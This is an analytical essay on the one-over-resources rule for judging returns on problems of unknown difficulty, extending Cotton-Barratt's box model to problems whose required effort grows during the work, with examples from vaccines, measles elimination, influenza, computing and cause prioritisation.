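# Research problems whose required effort grows during the work, and the one-over-resources rule

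## The argument for one-over-resources returns, and what it assumes

The one-over-resources rule is a rule of thumb for judging how much good further work would do on an unsolved problem whose difficulty nobody knows, even roughly. Under the rule, the chance that one more unit of work brings the solution is proportional to 1/R, where R is the total resources spent on the problem so far. If ten times as much work has already been done, the next unit is a tenth as likely to bring the solution. Donors and career advisers use this reasoning when they favour problems that few other people work on.

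The one-over-resources rule assumes that the amount of work a problem needs stays fixed. That seems safe for a question in pure mathematics. The Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, did not get harder because mathematicians worked on it. But some problems need more effort as people work on them, because computer attackers change their methods when defenders improve, bacteria evolve resistance to drugs, and finished work can come undone. To see what happens to the rule for these problems, one has to understand the argument for it.

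Owen Cotton-Barratt set out the argument in a 2014 essay on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford. The essay also appeared on a discussion forum as the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*.

### From an unknown threshold to a formula

Cotton-Barratt's examples include an economically efficient fusion reactor, the Goldbach conjecture and a concrete description of human values. He thought nobody could estimate the resources these would need, even to within a factor of ten. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but someone could produce a fair estimate of the cost.

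He reduced each problem to a single number, its required effort D, and did not try to model how research proceeds. The problem is completely solved when total effort reaches D, and the work achieves nothing before that. With hindsight, a graph of success against effort is a flat line at zero with one step up at D.

Nobody knows beforehand where the step is, so people can have at most a spread of beliefs about it. Cotton-Barratt suggested that someone is ignorant enough if there is no value X for which they put more than a 30 per cent probability on D lying between X and 10X. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of D takes up the same width, such a person's uncertainty smooths their beliefs into a curve that probably has a single hump and cannot be narrow. This curve is nowhere very far from flat, so he replaced it with a box, which is much easier to calculate with. The box gives equal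 probability to each doubling of required effort between a lowest value x and a highest value y. This is called a log-uniform prior (a "prior" is the belief someone holds before the evidence comes in). In the case he drew, the box stayed within roughly a factor of two of the curve over the curve's central range. The box needs ends because the total probability could not equal one if it stayed flat forever.

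The rule follows quickly. Call the width of the box w, so that w = ln(y/x). The probability lies evenly across that width, and the share of it below R is the distance from x to R divided by the whole:

chance of success by R = ln(R/x) / w

The marginal return, meaning the gain in the chance of success from one more unit of effort, is the slope of that curve. The slope of ln R is 1/R, which gives:

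marginal return = 1 / (wR)

You can see this without calculus. Every doubling of total effort adds the same chance of success, ln 2/w. Doubling from R takes another R units, so the average gain per unit is that fixed amount divided by R.

Both formulas describe the view from before the work begins. Someone who has already watched R units fail knows something more, namely that D is not below R. They should cut away the part of the box to the left of R and scale up what remains until it again adds up to one. The remaining share is ln(y/R)/w, and dividing the marginal return by it gives:

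marginal return after R units of failure = 1 / (R ln(y/R))

Cotton-Barratt also considered the case in which one does not know even the scale of the difficulty. Beliefs then follow a power law, and after R units of resources have been spent without success, they form a Pareto distribution, whose tail thins out at a rate set by a parameter α. The next unit succeeds with probability α/R. He credited Fallenstein and Mennen with proposing this model for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. The model gives the one-over-resources rule exactly and requires no estimate of an upper limit, but α is harder to guess than the endpoints of a box-shaped distribution.

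### A worked example

Suppose D lies between 10 and 10,000 units, where a unit might be a year of one researcher's time. Then w = ln(1,000) = 6.91. The range covers almost exactly ten doublings, and each adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success.

| Total effort (R) | Chance of success by R | Gain from the next unit, seen from the start | Gain from the next unit, after R units of failure |
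|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.145 points | 0.217 points |
| 200 | 43% | 0.072 points | 0.128 points |
| 1,000 | 67% | 0.0145 points | 0.043 points |
| 5,000 | 90% | 0.0029 points | 0.029 points |

The gain from the next unit, as estimated at the start, is a tenth as large at 1,000 units as at 100, as the rule requires. The last column falls more slowly, by a factor of five between 100 and 1,000 units, because each failure also moves the remaining probability closer to the top of the range. It reaches its minimum near 3,700 units (y divided by e) and then climbs, because someone certain that D is at most 10,000 must grow more hopeful as effort approaches 10,000. That climb is an artefact of the box's hard edge. For someone who has already seen failure, the one-over-resources rule is an approximation that holds best while total effort is still far below y.

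(By Cotton-Barratt's own test the example is slightly too confident. It puts a third of the probability on each factor of ten, where he suggested at most 30 per cent. He allowed the figure to move, and a slightly wider box changes little.)

The argument assumes that the problem has a solution. When a reader of the Global Priorities Project version raised this, Cotton-Barratt answered that if the chance of the problem being soluble is p, the value of working on it is p times what it would be if it were certainly soluble. That p has to be the current chance, which falls as work fails to solve the problem. In the earlier example, if the problem starts with an even chance of being soluble, that chance falls to 40 per cent after 100 units of unsuccessful work. The next unit then adds 0.087 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 0.217.

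The box is also a poor description once people know something about the problem's structure. If a task contains a tedious part that will certainly take 1,000 units, D cannot be below 1,000, and probability may be concentrated just above it. If a slow but certain method would take 100,000 units, there is a spike of probability there. One commenter on the 2022 forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior" and gave the COVID vaccine as a case where people knew more than that. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million was never going to produce and distribute a vaccine for billions of people, while increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion plausibly would. In these cases returns depart from the rule even though D is fixed, so they are separate from cases where D grows during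 the work.

### Why the rule favours neglected problems

In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt turned the chance of success into a value. Let B be the benefit of having the solution this year instead of next. An extra unit of effort today is then worth kB/R, where k is a constant that covers whatever else affects the chance of success. He noticed that the three terms match three questions that the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours were already asking informally about any cause. B is the problem's scale, k is its tractability, and 1/R is its neglectedness. Neglectedness means how few resources the problem receives, which people use as a sign that extra resources would do much good. He had not set out to reproduce their framework and took the match as some evidence that it was sound.

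Neglectedness carries so much weight, even though everyone is unsure how difficult the problem is, because the guess about difficulty enters the box model through a logarithm. In that model k equals p/ln(y/R), where p is now the chance of success by the time total effort reaches y. If two people agree on p, but one thinks the problem could take up to 100 times the effort so far and the other thinks it could take up to a million times, the logarithms are 4.6 and 13.8. Their ten-thousandfold disagreement about the upper limit becomes a threefold disagreement about the value of the next unit. Differences in R are not reduced in this way. If one problem has had a thousandth of the effort that another has had, and the two are otherwise alike, the formula makes the next unit a thousand times more valuable on the neglected problem. R can also be counted, at least roughly.

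*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* extends this argument, starting from a problem with a 10 per cent chance of being solved by the next doubling of resources, as in the example above. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10 per cent chance, and most problems that are soluble in theory should be more tractable than that. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved by the next doubling, and such problems are rare. The tractability of most problems should therefore vary by a factor of about 100, whereas neglectedness can vary by a factor of a million in the scoring scheme that 80,000 Hours uses.

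For quick estimates, Cotton-Barratt used annual spending in place of total spending, which stays proportional to it as long as funding grows at a steady rate. His example was nuclear fusion, with three inputs: spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and an even chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. That gives 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22 of benefit per extra dollar. He offered this estimate as a reason to do a more careful calculation with better-researched numbers. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (Cotton-Barratt 2014), an overview of the series, describes the basic models as crude but easy to work with, and as a starting point for more sophisticated ones.

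### Whole fields of problems

A companion argument reaches a similar curve for entire fields, such as a branch of science. Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns", a phrase already used as the title of a chapter, *The Law of Logarithmic Returns* (2009), in a reader on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. Suppose the difficulties of the problems spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, the harder problems are no more valuable on average than the easier ones, and no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. Each order of magnitude then holds a similar number of problems with a similar total benefit, but solving them takes about ten times the resources needed for the previous one, so every doubling of resources yields roughly the same benefit. This curve describes what a field actually produces, while the curve for a single problem describes only what people should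 expect. The order in which researchers take up the problems makes some difference. Cotton-Barratt tried a case with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last, and spread effort evenly over all the unsolved ones. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units the marginal return fell by a factor of 1.4, where the law predicts 2; with 200 problems it fell by 1.9. He suspected that the gap came from the model running out of problems, which real fields seldom do. In *Part 4* of the series, Cotton-Barratt (2015) looked for evidence in drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the history of research. According to the forum post *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy treats its returns as logarithmic by default and cites Cotton-Barratt's model.

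### The premises a moving target could break

Cotton-Barratt's 2014 essay acknowledges that "assuming a fixed difficulty is a simplification," because resources are not all alike and researchers can be lucky or unlucky. He expected that a fuller treatment would not change the results by much. But both reasons concern random variation around a fixed requirement, and he did not discuss a requirement that grows during the work.

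Later theorists have relaxed the shortcut in the direction he had in mind. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, modelled a solver who tries one approach after another without knowing which could work, or whether the problem is easy or hard. Failure may mean that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard, so the solver's best policy is sometimes to return to abandoned ideas. But the model fixes the problem's difficulty at the outset. If the target moves during the work, failure may also mean that the problem has become harder.

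The one-over-resources rule depends on four premises that a moving target could break:

1. D is fixed. The formulas compare a growing R with a threshold that stands still. The update after failure needs this as well, because R units of failure rule out every value of D below R only if the requirement has not shifted along the way.
2. The problem needs solving only once. Cotton-Barratt restricted the model to one-off problems, "the kind of problem we only need to solve once", with research questions as the central case. His follow-up also assumes that a solution is worth as much in a given year however long people have already had it. A remedy that wears off violates that, even if finding the first remedy never got any harder.
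3. Past work keeps its value. R is a running total in which a unit of effort from fifty years ago counts exactly as much as one from last week, and the model never deducts anything for work that has gone out of date.
4. Nobody responds to the work. The follow-up essay states a narrow version of this, "unresponsive funding", on which other funders carry on as they would have done anyway. Cotton-Barratt thought it could fail in either direction, since early work may attract money to a problem or persuade others that the best opportunities have gone. Neither essay considers an opponent. Political lobbying is nonetheless one of the first essay's own examples of a problem that might suit the model, and there the other side can lobby back.

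## What makes a problem a moving target

A moving target is a problem whose required effort rises while people work on it. Let D(t) be the total work that people must have done by time t to have solved the problem by then. In Cotton-Barratt's model, D(t) is constant. For a moving target, D(t) is larger at some later date than at the start, and people solve the problem only if their total effort R catches up with it. Suppose a problem needs 1,000 units of work today and the requirement rises by 50 units a year. A team that does 150 units a year catches up after ten years, having done 1,500 units, while a team that does 50 units a year never catches up.

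Comparing D(t) at two dates makes sense only if the goal and the unit of effort stay the same. The comparison also doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, since D(t) can rise without anybody noticing, or stay constant while people become more pessimistic about the problem.

### Four causes of growth

Sometimes the requirement rises over time regardless of what the workers do. Influenza viruses keep changing until the seasonal vaccine no longer matches them, and Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, note that this happens even without vaccination. Such cases violate the assumption that the requirement, D, is fixed.

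The same premise fails when other people's work changes what the workers have to deal with. A team that checks a program for security holes has more to check each time other programmers add a feature, and its task would stop growing if they stopped. AI alignment researchers may be in this position, since other people keep making AI systems more capable.

The effort a problem requires can also rise in response to the work itself, which violates the premise that nothing responds to the work. Kennedy and Read's best-documented example is Marek's disease, a chicken disease in which viral evolution undermined two generations of vaccines. The vaccines kept birds from falling ill but did not stop them from catching and spreading the virus, so it could multiply inside vaccinated birds and adapt to them.

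Finally, finished parts can come undone, as when a crop variety loses its resistance to a disease. The United States, for example, had held measles elimination status since 2000. According to Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026), the Pan American Health Organization withdrew that status on 17 November 2026, along with Mexico's and Bolivia's, because measles was again spreading continuously in all three countries. The main reason was that too few people were vaccinated. When the American count for 2026 passed 3,600 cases, 95 per cent of the patients were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status, according to *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*, from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. In such cases, the premise that past work keeps its value fails. One can count the loss as an increase in D or as a deduction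 from R, but not as both.

These causes can be told apart by asking what would happen if the workers stopped for ten years while everybody else carried on. If the requirement would stop rising, the workers' own efforts are pushing it up. If it would keep rising, the next question is whether it would stop if everybody else stopped too. Remaining work that somebody has already done once is a further clue that finished parts are coming undone. A problem can have several causes at once, and the dominant one affects how much working faster helps. It helps when the requirement rises over time regardless of the work, but it may be partly self-defeating when the requirement rises in response to the work.

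### Changes that resemble a moving target

People often say that a problem has become harder when they have only learned that it was hard all along. In the earlier example, where D lies between 10 and 10,000 units, D is at first equally likely to be above or below 316 units. After 1,000 units of failed work, that midpoint is 3,162. The estimate has risen tenfold, but D has not changed. The formula for returns after failure already includes this kind of learning, so such learning is no objection to the one-over-resources rule. Wu's model is also about learning, and Wu leaves to future research the case where solvers' own actions change how hard the remaining problem is. The target has moved if all the work done so far would have been enough had people done it at the very beginning, but is not enough now.

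A field can also become less productive because researchers take the easiest ideas first. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found research effort rising and research productivity falling across various industries, products and firms. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Either moving targets or a fixed pool of ideas could produce this pattern. If researchers have used up the easy ideas in a fixed pool, the next one takes more effort, but it would have taken just as much had somebody tried it first. Cotton-Barratt's fields of graded problems work this way, and every problem in them has a fixed D.

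The figure of 18 also depends on what counts as the same achievement, because a doubling today adds far more components than a doubling in 1971 did. A sceptical comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by the measure Bloom and colleagues use, but questions its use as the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues' data do not rule out moving targets in some of these industries. But rising effort per advance is weak evidence of a moving target, because the fixed-pool explanation also predicts it.

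An approaching deadline can also be mistaken for growth in the required effort. Suppose a space probe needs 1,000 units of work and has to launch in ten years. If nobody does anything for five years, the necessary pace doubles from 100 units a year to 200. The engineers will feel that the job has become harder, and their chance of finishing in time has fallen. But the job still takes 1,000 units, and they can just fit less work in before the launch.

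The last look-alike is a change in what people agree to call success. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* lists several meanings that experts have given to "eradication", including extinction of the pathogen and control to the point where transmission stops within a specified area. By the area-based definition, the United States had eradicated measles in 2000, while by the extinction definition nobody has yet eradicated smallpox, because laboratories still hold the virus. A workshop in 1997 settled on a set of terms, but a year later a conference group whose report was published by CDC, the American public health agency, proposed revising them. Such a revision can move a disease from "solved" to "unsolved" without any change in the disease. One therefore has to fix the goal before asking whether D has risen, because a more demanding goal is a new problem with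 its own D.

### Requirements met once and requirements met continuously

The terms from the 1997 workshop are useful beyond medicine because they depend partly on whether work must continue after success. As Dowdle reports them, "elimination" means that a disease or infection has fallen to zero in a defined area, but people must continue their measures to keep it there. "Eradication" means a permanent fall to zero worldwide, after which the measures are no longer needed. The workshop's examples were measles and polio for elimination of infection, and smallpox for eradication.

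If a requirement has to be met only once, the problem is solved when total effort reaches D(t), and later changes in D(t) don't matter. If the requirement has to be met continuously, the problem stays solved only while somebody maintains the solution. When reaching that state takes D units of effort and upkeep takes m units a year, keeping the problem solved for T years takes D + mT units. Because this total grows with T, no fixed amount of effort solves the problem permanently, even if m never rises.

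This contradicts the premise that a problem needs solving only once, and it changes what a donor should ask. For a theorem or an eradication campaign, a donor can sensibly ask how likely the next unit of work is to bring the solution. Once a country has eliminated measles, the next unit of work instead prolongs the time without measles or lowers the chance of losing that status. The total spent since the first vaccination campaign is little help in judging how valuable that is. When PAHO withdrew the three countries' status, its director, Jarbas Barbosa, said that elimination "is not a trophy that is won once", as quoted in Inquisitr's *PAHO strips US, Mexico and Bolivia of measles elimination status* (2026).

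The history of measles in the Americas supports this. The region gained measles-free status in 2016, lost it two years later, regained it in 2024 and lost it again in 2025, according to JUCM (2025), a journal for urgent-care clinicians. The region lost its status in 2025 because Canada, which had been free of endemic measles since 1998, lost its own. PAHO (2025) found that the virus had circulated in Canada for at least 12 months. According to CIDRAP's *Canada loses measles elimination status after record year of outbreaks* (2025), Canada now has to interrupt transmission of the outbreak strain for 12 months to regain its status. The risk of reintroduction will last until measles is gone worldwide. So whether a requirement is continuous can depend on how much of the problem people take on. Keeping one country free of measles takes continuous work while the virus circulates elsewhere, whereas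 eradicating it everywhere would be far harder but would have to be done only once.

### A theorem, two diseases and a long computation

Proving a conjecture such as Goldbach's is the clearest example of a fixed target, because a proof would remain valid. Cotton-Barratt observes that a question can be extremely hard to answer the first time but is trivial to answer again. New methods from other branches of mathematics might make a proof easier to find, so the required effort probably falls if it changes at all.

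Smallpox is a less obvious case, since the virus that caused it could evolve and people still eradicated it. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* (Meyer, Ehmann and Smith, 2020) traces the campaign from a 1959 World Health Assembly resolution, through slow early progress, to an intensified programme begun in 1967. Health workers looked for new cases, isolated the patients, and vaccinated and quarantined their contacts. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

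During the campaign smallpox was a moving target, if a slow one. Every year brought new children who had no immunity, so vaccinators had to repeat part of their work. But no strain able to spread between vaccinated people ever emerged, and Kennedy and Read attribute the campaign's success to this. In their account, vaccines are generally hard to escape because they act before a pathogen has multiplied, which leaves few mutants to select from, and because they train the immune system to attack many parts of the pathogen at once. (The Marek's disease vaccines lacked the advantage of acting early, since the virus still reached large numbers in vaccinated birds.) Meyer and colleagues add other favourable facts: smallpox had no animal host and caused no latent infections, its rash was easy to recognise, and one dose of vaccine gave lasting protection.

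Few diseases offer such conditions. A task force that reviewed more than 80 candidates in 1993 judged six eradicable, Dowdle reports. According to *Towards Global HPV Eradication*, smallpox and rinderpest, a disease of cattle, are still the only viral diseases that vaccination has removed from the world. Even smallpox stays eradicated only if nobody brings it back. Two laboratories, in Russia and the United States, still keep the virus, and because vaccination programmes have ended, people would have much less protection against a release now than in 1977. But guarding two laboratories takes far less work than vaccinating the world.

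Influenza vaccines need continual updating because the viruses in circulation keep evolving. WHO (2026) convenes experts twice a year to choose the strains for the next vaccine. The number of strains they change varies. Two of the three changed between WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2025), which covered the southern hemisphere's 2026 season, and the February 2026 edition for the northern hemisphere. In September 2026 the experts kept all three, but they still had to review the evidence before deciding.

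The vaccine can also become outdated before anyone receives it. Manufacturers need at least six months to produce the doses, and in October 2025 researchers reported a new variant, subclade K, after that winter's vaccines had already gone out. CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains* gives early Canadian results in which the mismatched vaccine was still 37 per cent effective at preventing subclade K infections that needed medical help. The total work needed to remain protected grows every year, even if each year's vaccine is no harder to make than the last.

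In the last case the target moves closer. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), asked when an astronomer with a long calculation and a fixed budget should buy a computer. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a job would take N months on today's machine and the astronomer waits s months before buying one, then:

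time until the job is finished = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Waiting s months delays the start but shortens the calculation. For a job under 26 months, the delay is always longer than the time it saves, so the astronomer should start at once. For a longer job of N months, the best wait is 26 × ln(N/26) months. A job of 41.2 months calls for a wait of one year and then finishes 3.25 months sooner than it would with an immediate start. By the same formula, an astronomer with a ten-year job should wait about 40 months and would finish after 66 months, including the wait.

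The example shows why the unit of effort has to stay the same. The job always takes the same number of arithmetic operations, but the number of months it takes on a machine of a given price halves every year and a half. Research has the same ambiguity whenever tools improve, because a problem may need fewer years of a researcher's time even though the problem is unchanged. Decisions about how to spend money or working time depend on the months and researcher-years, so here D(t) falls.

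The astronomer's required effort falls during a year of waiting only because chip researchers keep working, and Bloom and colleagues' figures show that each doubling now takes much more research than it used to. Programmers have the opposite effect on a security team, whose job grows as they add features. Waiting also helps only while the trend lasts. Once it ends, an astronomer who waits finishes later. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the waiting calculation, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

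## How returns change when the required effort rises

When a problem gets harder while people work on it, further work often doesn't lose value. Depending on why the required effort rises, the next unit of work can be worth as much as before, several times more, or nothing. The results below are original calculations from Cotton-Barratt's box model, not published findings. They use the earlier example, in which the original difficulty D lies between x = 10 and y = 10,000 units, w is 6.91, and each doubling of effort adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success.

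With a moving target, total effort overstates how far the work has got. Effective effort, written E, is the part of total effort that counts against the original difficulty. If 1,000 units of work today get a team only as far as 100 units would have done at the start, then R is 1,000 and E is 100. While E lies between x and y:

chance of success = ln(E/x) / w

marginal return = (fraction by which one more unit raises E) / w

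The second line is the slope of the first. When the target is fixed, E equals R, so one more unit of resources raises E by the fraction 1/R, which matches the one-over-resources rule.

### When the requirement grows by a factor

Suppose that by some date T a problem needs g times its original effort, for reasons the workers cannot influence. The number g is the growth factor. The work done is enough if R is at least gD, or in other words if D is at most R/g. Effective effort is therefore R/g, and:

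chance of success at T = ln(R/(gx)) / w = ln(R/x)/w − ln(g)/w

Growth costs about ten percentage points for every doubling of the requirement. But the cost does not depend on R, so it drops out of the slope:

marginal return = 1 / (wR)

After 1,000 units of work on a problem that has become ten times harder, the chance of success is 33 per cent instead of 67 per cent. The next unit of work adds 0.0145 percentage points whether or not the problem has become harder, because two effects cancel. Each unit now counts as only a tenth of an original unit, but effective effort is 100 units instead of 1,000, and the log-uniform prior puts ten times as much probability on each unit of difficulty at 100 as at 1,000.

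This helps donors because g is hard to estimate. Suppose one donor thinks the requirement has doubled during those 1,000 units and another thinks it has grown fiftyfold. The first puts the chance of success at 57 per cent and the second at 10 per cent, but they agree about the value of the next unit.

Growth in the required effort lowers the marginal return after failure, but the growth factor g enters only through a logarithm. If the requirement has grown tenfold, 1,000 units of failed work rule out only difficulties below 100. As long as R/g is at its highest value so far, the marginal return after failure is 1/(R ln(gy/R)). In the tenfold case, the return on the next unit is 0.022 percentage points, compared with 0.043 for a fixed target.

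So far the question has been whether the solution is good enough at date T, as with a flood wall that has to hold when the storm arrives. If the problem only has to be solved once, an earlier success also counts, and the chance of success depends on the highest value R/g has reached. Suppose a team does 500 units of work before the requirement begins to grow. Some years later it has done 1,000 units in total, but the requirement has grown fivefold, so effective effort R/g has fallen to 200. If the original difficulty had been 200 or less, the team would have solved the problem before the growth began. Even if the requirement now stops growing, the next 1,500 units won't improve the team's chance of success, because R/g returns to its earlier peak of 500 only when total effort reaches 2,500.

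Steady funding eventually stops improving the chance of success if the requirement grows exponentially. If a team starts from nothing and does 100 units of work a year while the requirement doubles every ten years, its effective effort peaks at 531 units after a little over 14 years. It then declines because each year's work adds an ever smaller percentage to the total while the requirement keeps growing by 7 per cent a year. The team's chance of success never exceeds 57 per cent. A team with twice the yearly budget peaks at the same time with twice the effective effort, which raises its best chance by ten percentage points. For such a problem, doubling the yearly pace helps more than continuing for longer at the old pace, which eventually achieves nothing.

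### A race between effort and requirement

In this example, total effort starts at 100 units and doubles every two years. The table gives the chance that the work done by each date is enough, for one fixed requirement and two growing ones.

| Year | Total effort (R) | Fixed requirement | Requirement doubles every three years | Requirement doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
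| 2 | 200 | 43% | 37% | 23% |
| 4 | 400 | 53% | 40% | 13% |
| 6 | 800 | 63% | 43% | 3% |
| 12 | 6,400 | 94% | 53% | 0% |

The team's effort doubles every two years, and with a fixed requirement each doubling raises its odds by ten points. If the requirement doubles every three years, then over six years effort doubles three times and the requirement twice, so effective effort doubles only once and a ten-point gain takes six years. If the requirement doubles every year, effective effort halves every two years, and the odds fall by ten points over the same period.

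In year 6 the next unit of work adds 0.018 points in all three races, although the chances of success are 63, 43 and 3 per cent. A team therefore cannot tell from its marginal return whether it is winning. If one success is permanently enough, the team in the last column keeps its initial 33 per cent chance of success and gains nothing from its later work, even though that work grows by 41 per cent a year.

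Halving g adds the same ten points as doubling R, because the chance of success depends only on their ratio. In the losing race, doubling total effort once restores the odds of two years earlier, but they then fall as before. Reversing the decline requires changing the growth rate of either total effort or required effort.

### An added burden

Sometimes a problem acquires extra work that has nothing to do with how hard it was originally. A regulator might start to demand a safety trial costing 80 units, whether the drug was easy or hard to discover. If the burden is M units, the problem needs D + M, effective effort is R − M, and:

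chance of success = ln((R − M)/x) / w

marginal return = 1 / (w(R − M))

With resources R = 100 and a burden M = 80, effective effort is 20. The chance of success falls from 33 to 10 per cent, but the next unit of resources adds 0.72 percentage points instead of 0.145, about five times as much. The first 80 units cover the burden, and each further unit adds fully to effective effort.

A fivefold growth in the requirement would also have cut effective effort to 20 and the chance to 10 per cent. But each new unit would then count as a fifth of a unit, and the marginal return would still be 0.145 points. So knowing that a problem has become harder, or even how much the odds have fallen, isn't enough to work out the marginal return.

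At R = 85 the next unit is worth nothing, because effective effort is only 5 and the problem cannot be solved with so little. Returns jump to 1.45 points at 90 units and then decline. The one-over-resources rule would rate the problem more highly at 85 units than at 100, even though the next unit is worth more at 100. A problem can therefore be too neglected for a small contribution to do any good.

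The forum writer saulius (2020) reached this conclusion from experience in *A cause can be too neglected*. He had looked into baitfish, fish stocking and rodents fed to pet snakes, and at first saw it as an advantage that almost nobody worked on them. Then he noticed how much set-up work was needed. Newcomers have to build up knowledge from scratch, a new organisation consists entirely of beginners, and supporters have to start caring about an unfamiliar problem. In the comments, a reader quotes Caspar Oesterheld's guess that in most cause areas the first $10,000 goes on prioritising, organising and interventions that later turn out to be suboptimal. Set-up work is needed from the start, so it doesn't make the required effort grow during the work, but returns are calculated the same way whether the extra effort is needed from the start or added later.

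One objection in that discussion is that tractability already covers this, because a problem has low tractability if a small increase in resources solves little of it. saulius agreed that the framework stays true by definition but found it confusing to use for new causes. The formula supports him. In the original box model, a one per cent increase in effort adds 0.145 points at any level of R, so people can judge tractability and neglectedness separately and multiply them. With a burden of 80, the same increase adds nothing at R = 85, 0.72 points at R = 100 and 0.16 points at R = 1,000. Tractability then depends on how much work people have already done, so it is no longer a separate factor.

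Other forum posts criticize the neglectedness heuristic more broadly. *Against neglectedness* calls it inapplicable where work does comparatively little good until someone combines it all at the end. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns do not guarantee that money does more good on a more neglected problem. A burden, for example, can make the next unit more valuable on the less neglected problem. That unit yields 0.72 points on a problem with 100 units behind it and a burden of 80, but 0.29 on an unburdened problem with only 50 units behind it, although returns diminish on both.

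What should a donor do about a burdened problem that nobody has touched? Another commenter suggested judging neglectedness by the size of investment one is prepared to make, since a large sum may get past the set-up costs when a small one would not. In the example with a burden of 80, the best average return comes from committing about 157 units, which buys a 30 per cent chance, or 0.19 points per unit. A donor who splits 157 units evenly between two such problems gets nothing from either. Without the burden, the best first commitment would be only 27 units. (The size of M is open to dispute, of course. The same commenter thought that expertise from other animal campaigns would transfer to baitfish and snakes, while saulius doubted that corporate campaigns would work on companies whose customers don't care about animal welfare.)

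A burden affects marginal returns less as total resources grow. The Global Priorities Project essay suggests that returns to a task with a predictable part of known size might still be roughly logarithmic in the upper tail. This is consistent with the formula, in which a burden of 80 puts the marginal return at R = 1,000 only 9 per cent above the one-over-resources figure.

If the burden keeps growing, however, a modest increase in pace is unusually valuable to a team that is barely keeping ahead of it. Suppose the burden grows by 50 units a year and a team does 60. After ten years the team has done 600 units, of which 100 are effective, and has a 33 per cent chance of success. At 70 units a year, it would have 200 effective units and a 43 per cent chance. Doing 17 per cent more work doubles the effective units because the burden takes up most of the work in either case.

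### When the requirement responds to the work

In both cases so far, the required effort would have risen whatever the workers did. Political lobbying is different, since a bigger campaign may provoke a bigger counter-campaign. Wu also mentions that a badly implemented policy may make later policies less effective.

Let the response exponent β be the percentage by which the required effort rises when total effort rises by one per cent. Counting from the first unit of work, the problem then needs D·R^β. The work is enough if R is at least D·R^β. Dividing both sides by R^β shows that effective effort is R^(1−β), so that:

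chance of success = ((1 − β) ln R − ln x) / w

marginal return = (1 − β) / (wR)

If β is one half, each doubling of effort adds five percentage points to the chance of success instead of ten, and the next unit is worth half as much at every level of R. The response may begin after the first unit, for example once opponents notice the work. If it begins at 100 units, the chance of success is still 33 per cent at that point and reaches 50 per cent at 1,000 units, compared with 67 per cent for a fixed target. A later start leaves a higher chance of success than a response from the first unit would, but the marginal return is still halved once the response begins.

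At β = 1 the requirement rises as fast as the effort, and further work achieves nothing. Above 1, further work lowers the chance that the solution is good enough at a given date. With β = 1.2, each doubling of effort lowers that chance by two percentage points. If one success settles the problem permanently, the return is zero instead of negative, because further work can't undo a success the team has already had.

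When the work itself raises the required effort, the increase can look just like one with outside causes. Suppose total effort has risen from 100 to 1,000 units while the requirement has tripled. The chance of success today is the same whatever caused the increase. If the requirement would have tripled anyway, the next unit of effort adds 0.0145 points to that chance. If the work caused all of the increase, β is about 0.48 and the next unit adds 0.0076 points.

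Work that provokes a response does not always have a lower marginal return. Suppose every unit of work creates half a unit of clean-up. Then the problem needs D + R/2, effective effort is R/2, and the marginal return is still 1/(wR). The clean-up acts like a constant growth factor of two, which subtracts ten points once and then cancels out of the marginal return. If every unit of work created a whole unit of clean-up, the team would never finish. A response exponent describes a worse case than a constant factor, because each doubling of effort multiplies the requirement again.

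### How far these results depend on the model

The growth factor cancels because the log-uniform prior gives equal probability to equal ratios. Making a problem g times harder is equivalent to measuring effort in units g times as large, and changing the unit leaves this prior unchanged. With a different prior, the factor does not cancel. If every difficulty up to 10,000 units is considered equally likely, each unit of work on a fixed target adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success, and tenfold growth cuts this to 0.001.

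Cotton-Barratt's box approximates a curve with a single peak. When the required effort grows, effective effort moves back along that curve towards easier difficulties. This raises the marginal return if the work had already passed the peak and lowers it if the work had not yet reached it. The box is within about a factor of two of the curve over the central range, so growth within that range can change the marginal return by a factor of about four at most, however large g is, which seems tolerable for estimates this rough.

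The ends of the range are a bigger concern because they move. If the required effort grows by a factor g, the rule holds for total effort between gx and gy rather than between x and y. After tenfold growth in the example, the first 100 units gain nothing, but returns continue up to 100,000 units. A team that had done 20,000 units would certainly have solved the fixed problem, but would have a 77 per cent chance of having solved the growing one and could still raise that chance with more work.

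So g does matter to someone who isn't sure that R/g is still in the range. Their marginal return is q/(wR), where q is the probability that it is. If they think there is a 40 per cent chance that the work has fallen hopelessly far behind the requirement, the next unit is worth 60 per cent of the usual figure. Because x is a guess, "worth nothing" is also best read as "worth very little". In the losing race above, effective effort drops below 10 units after about six and a half years, but with x = 1 the chance of success would have lasted until the fourteenth year.

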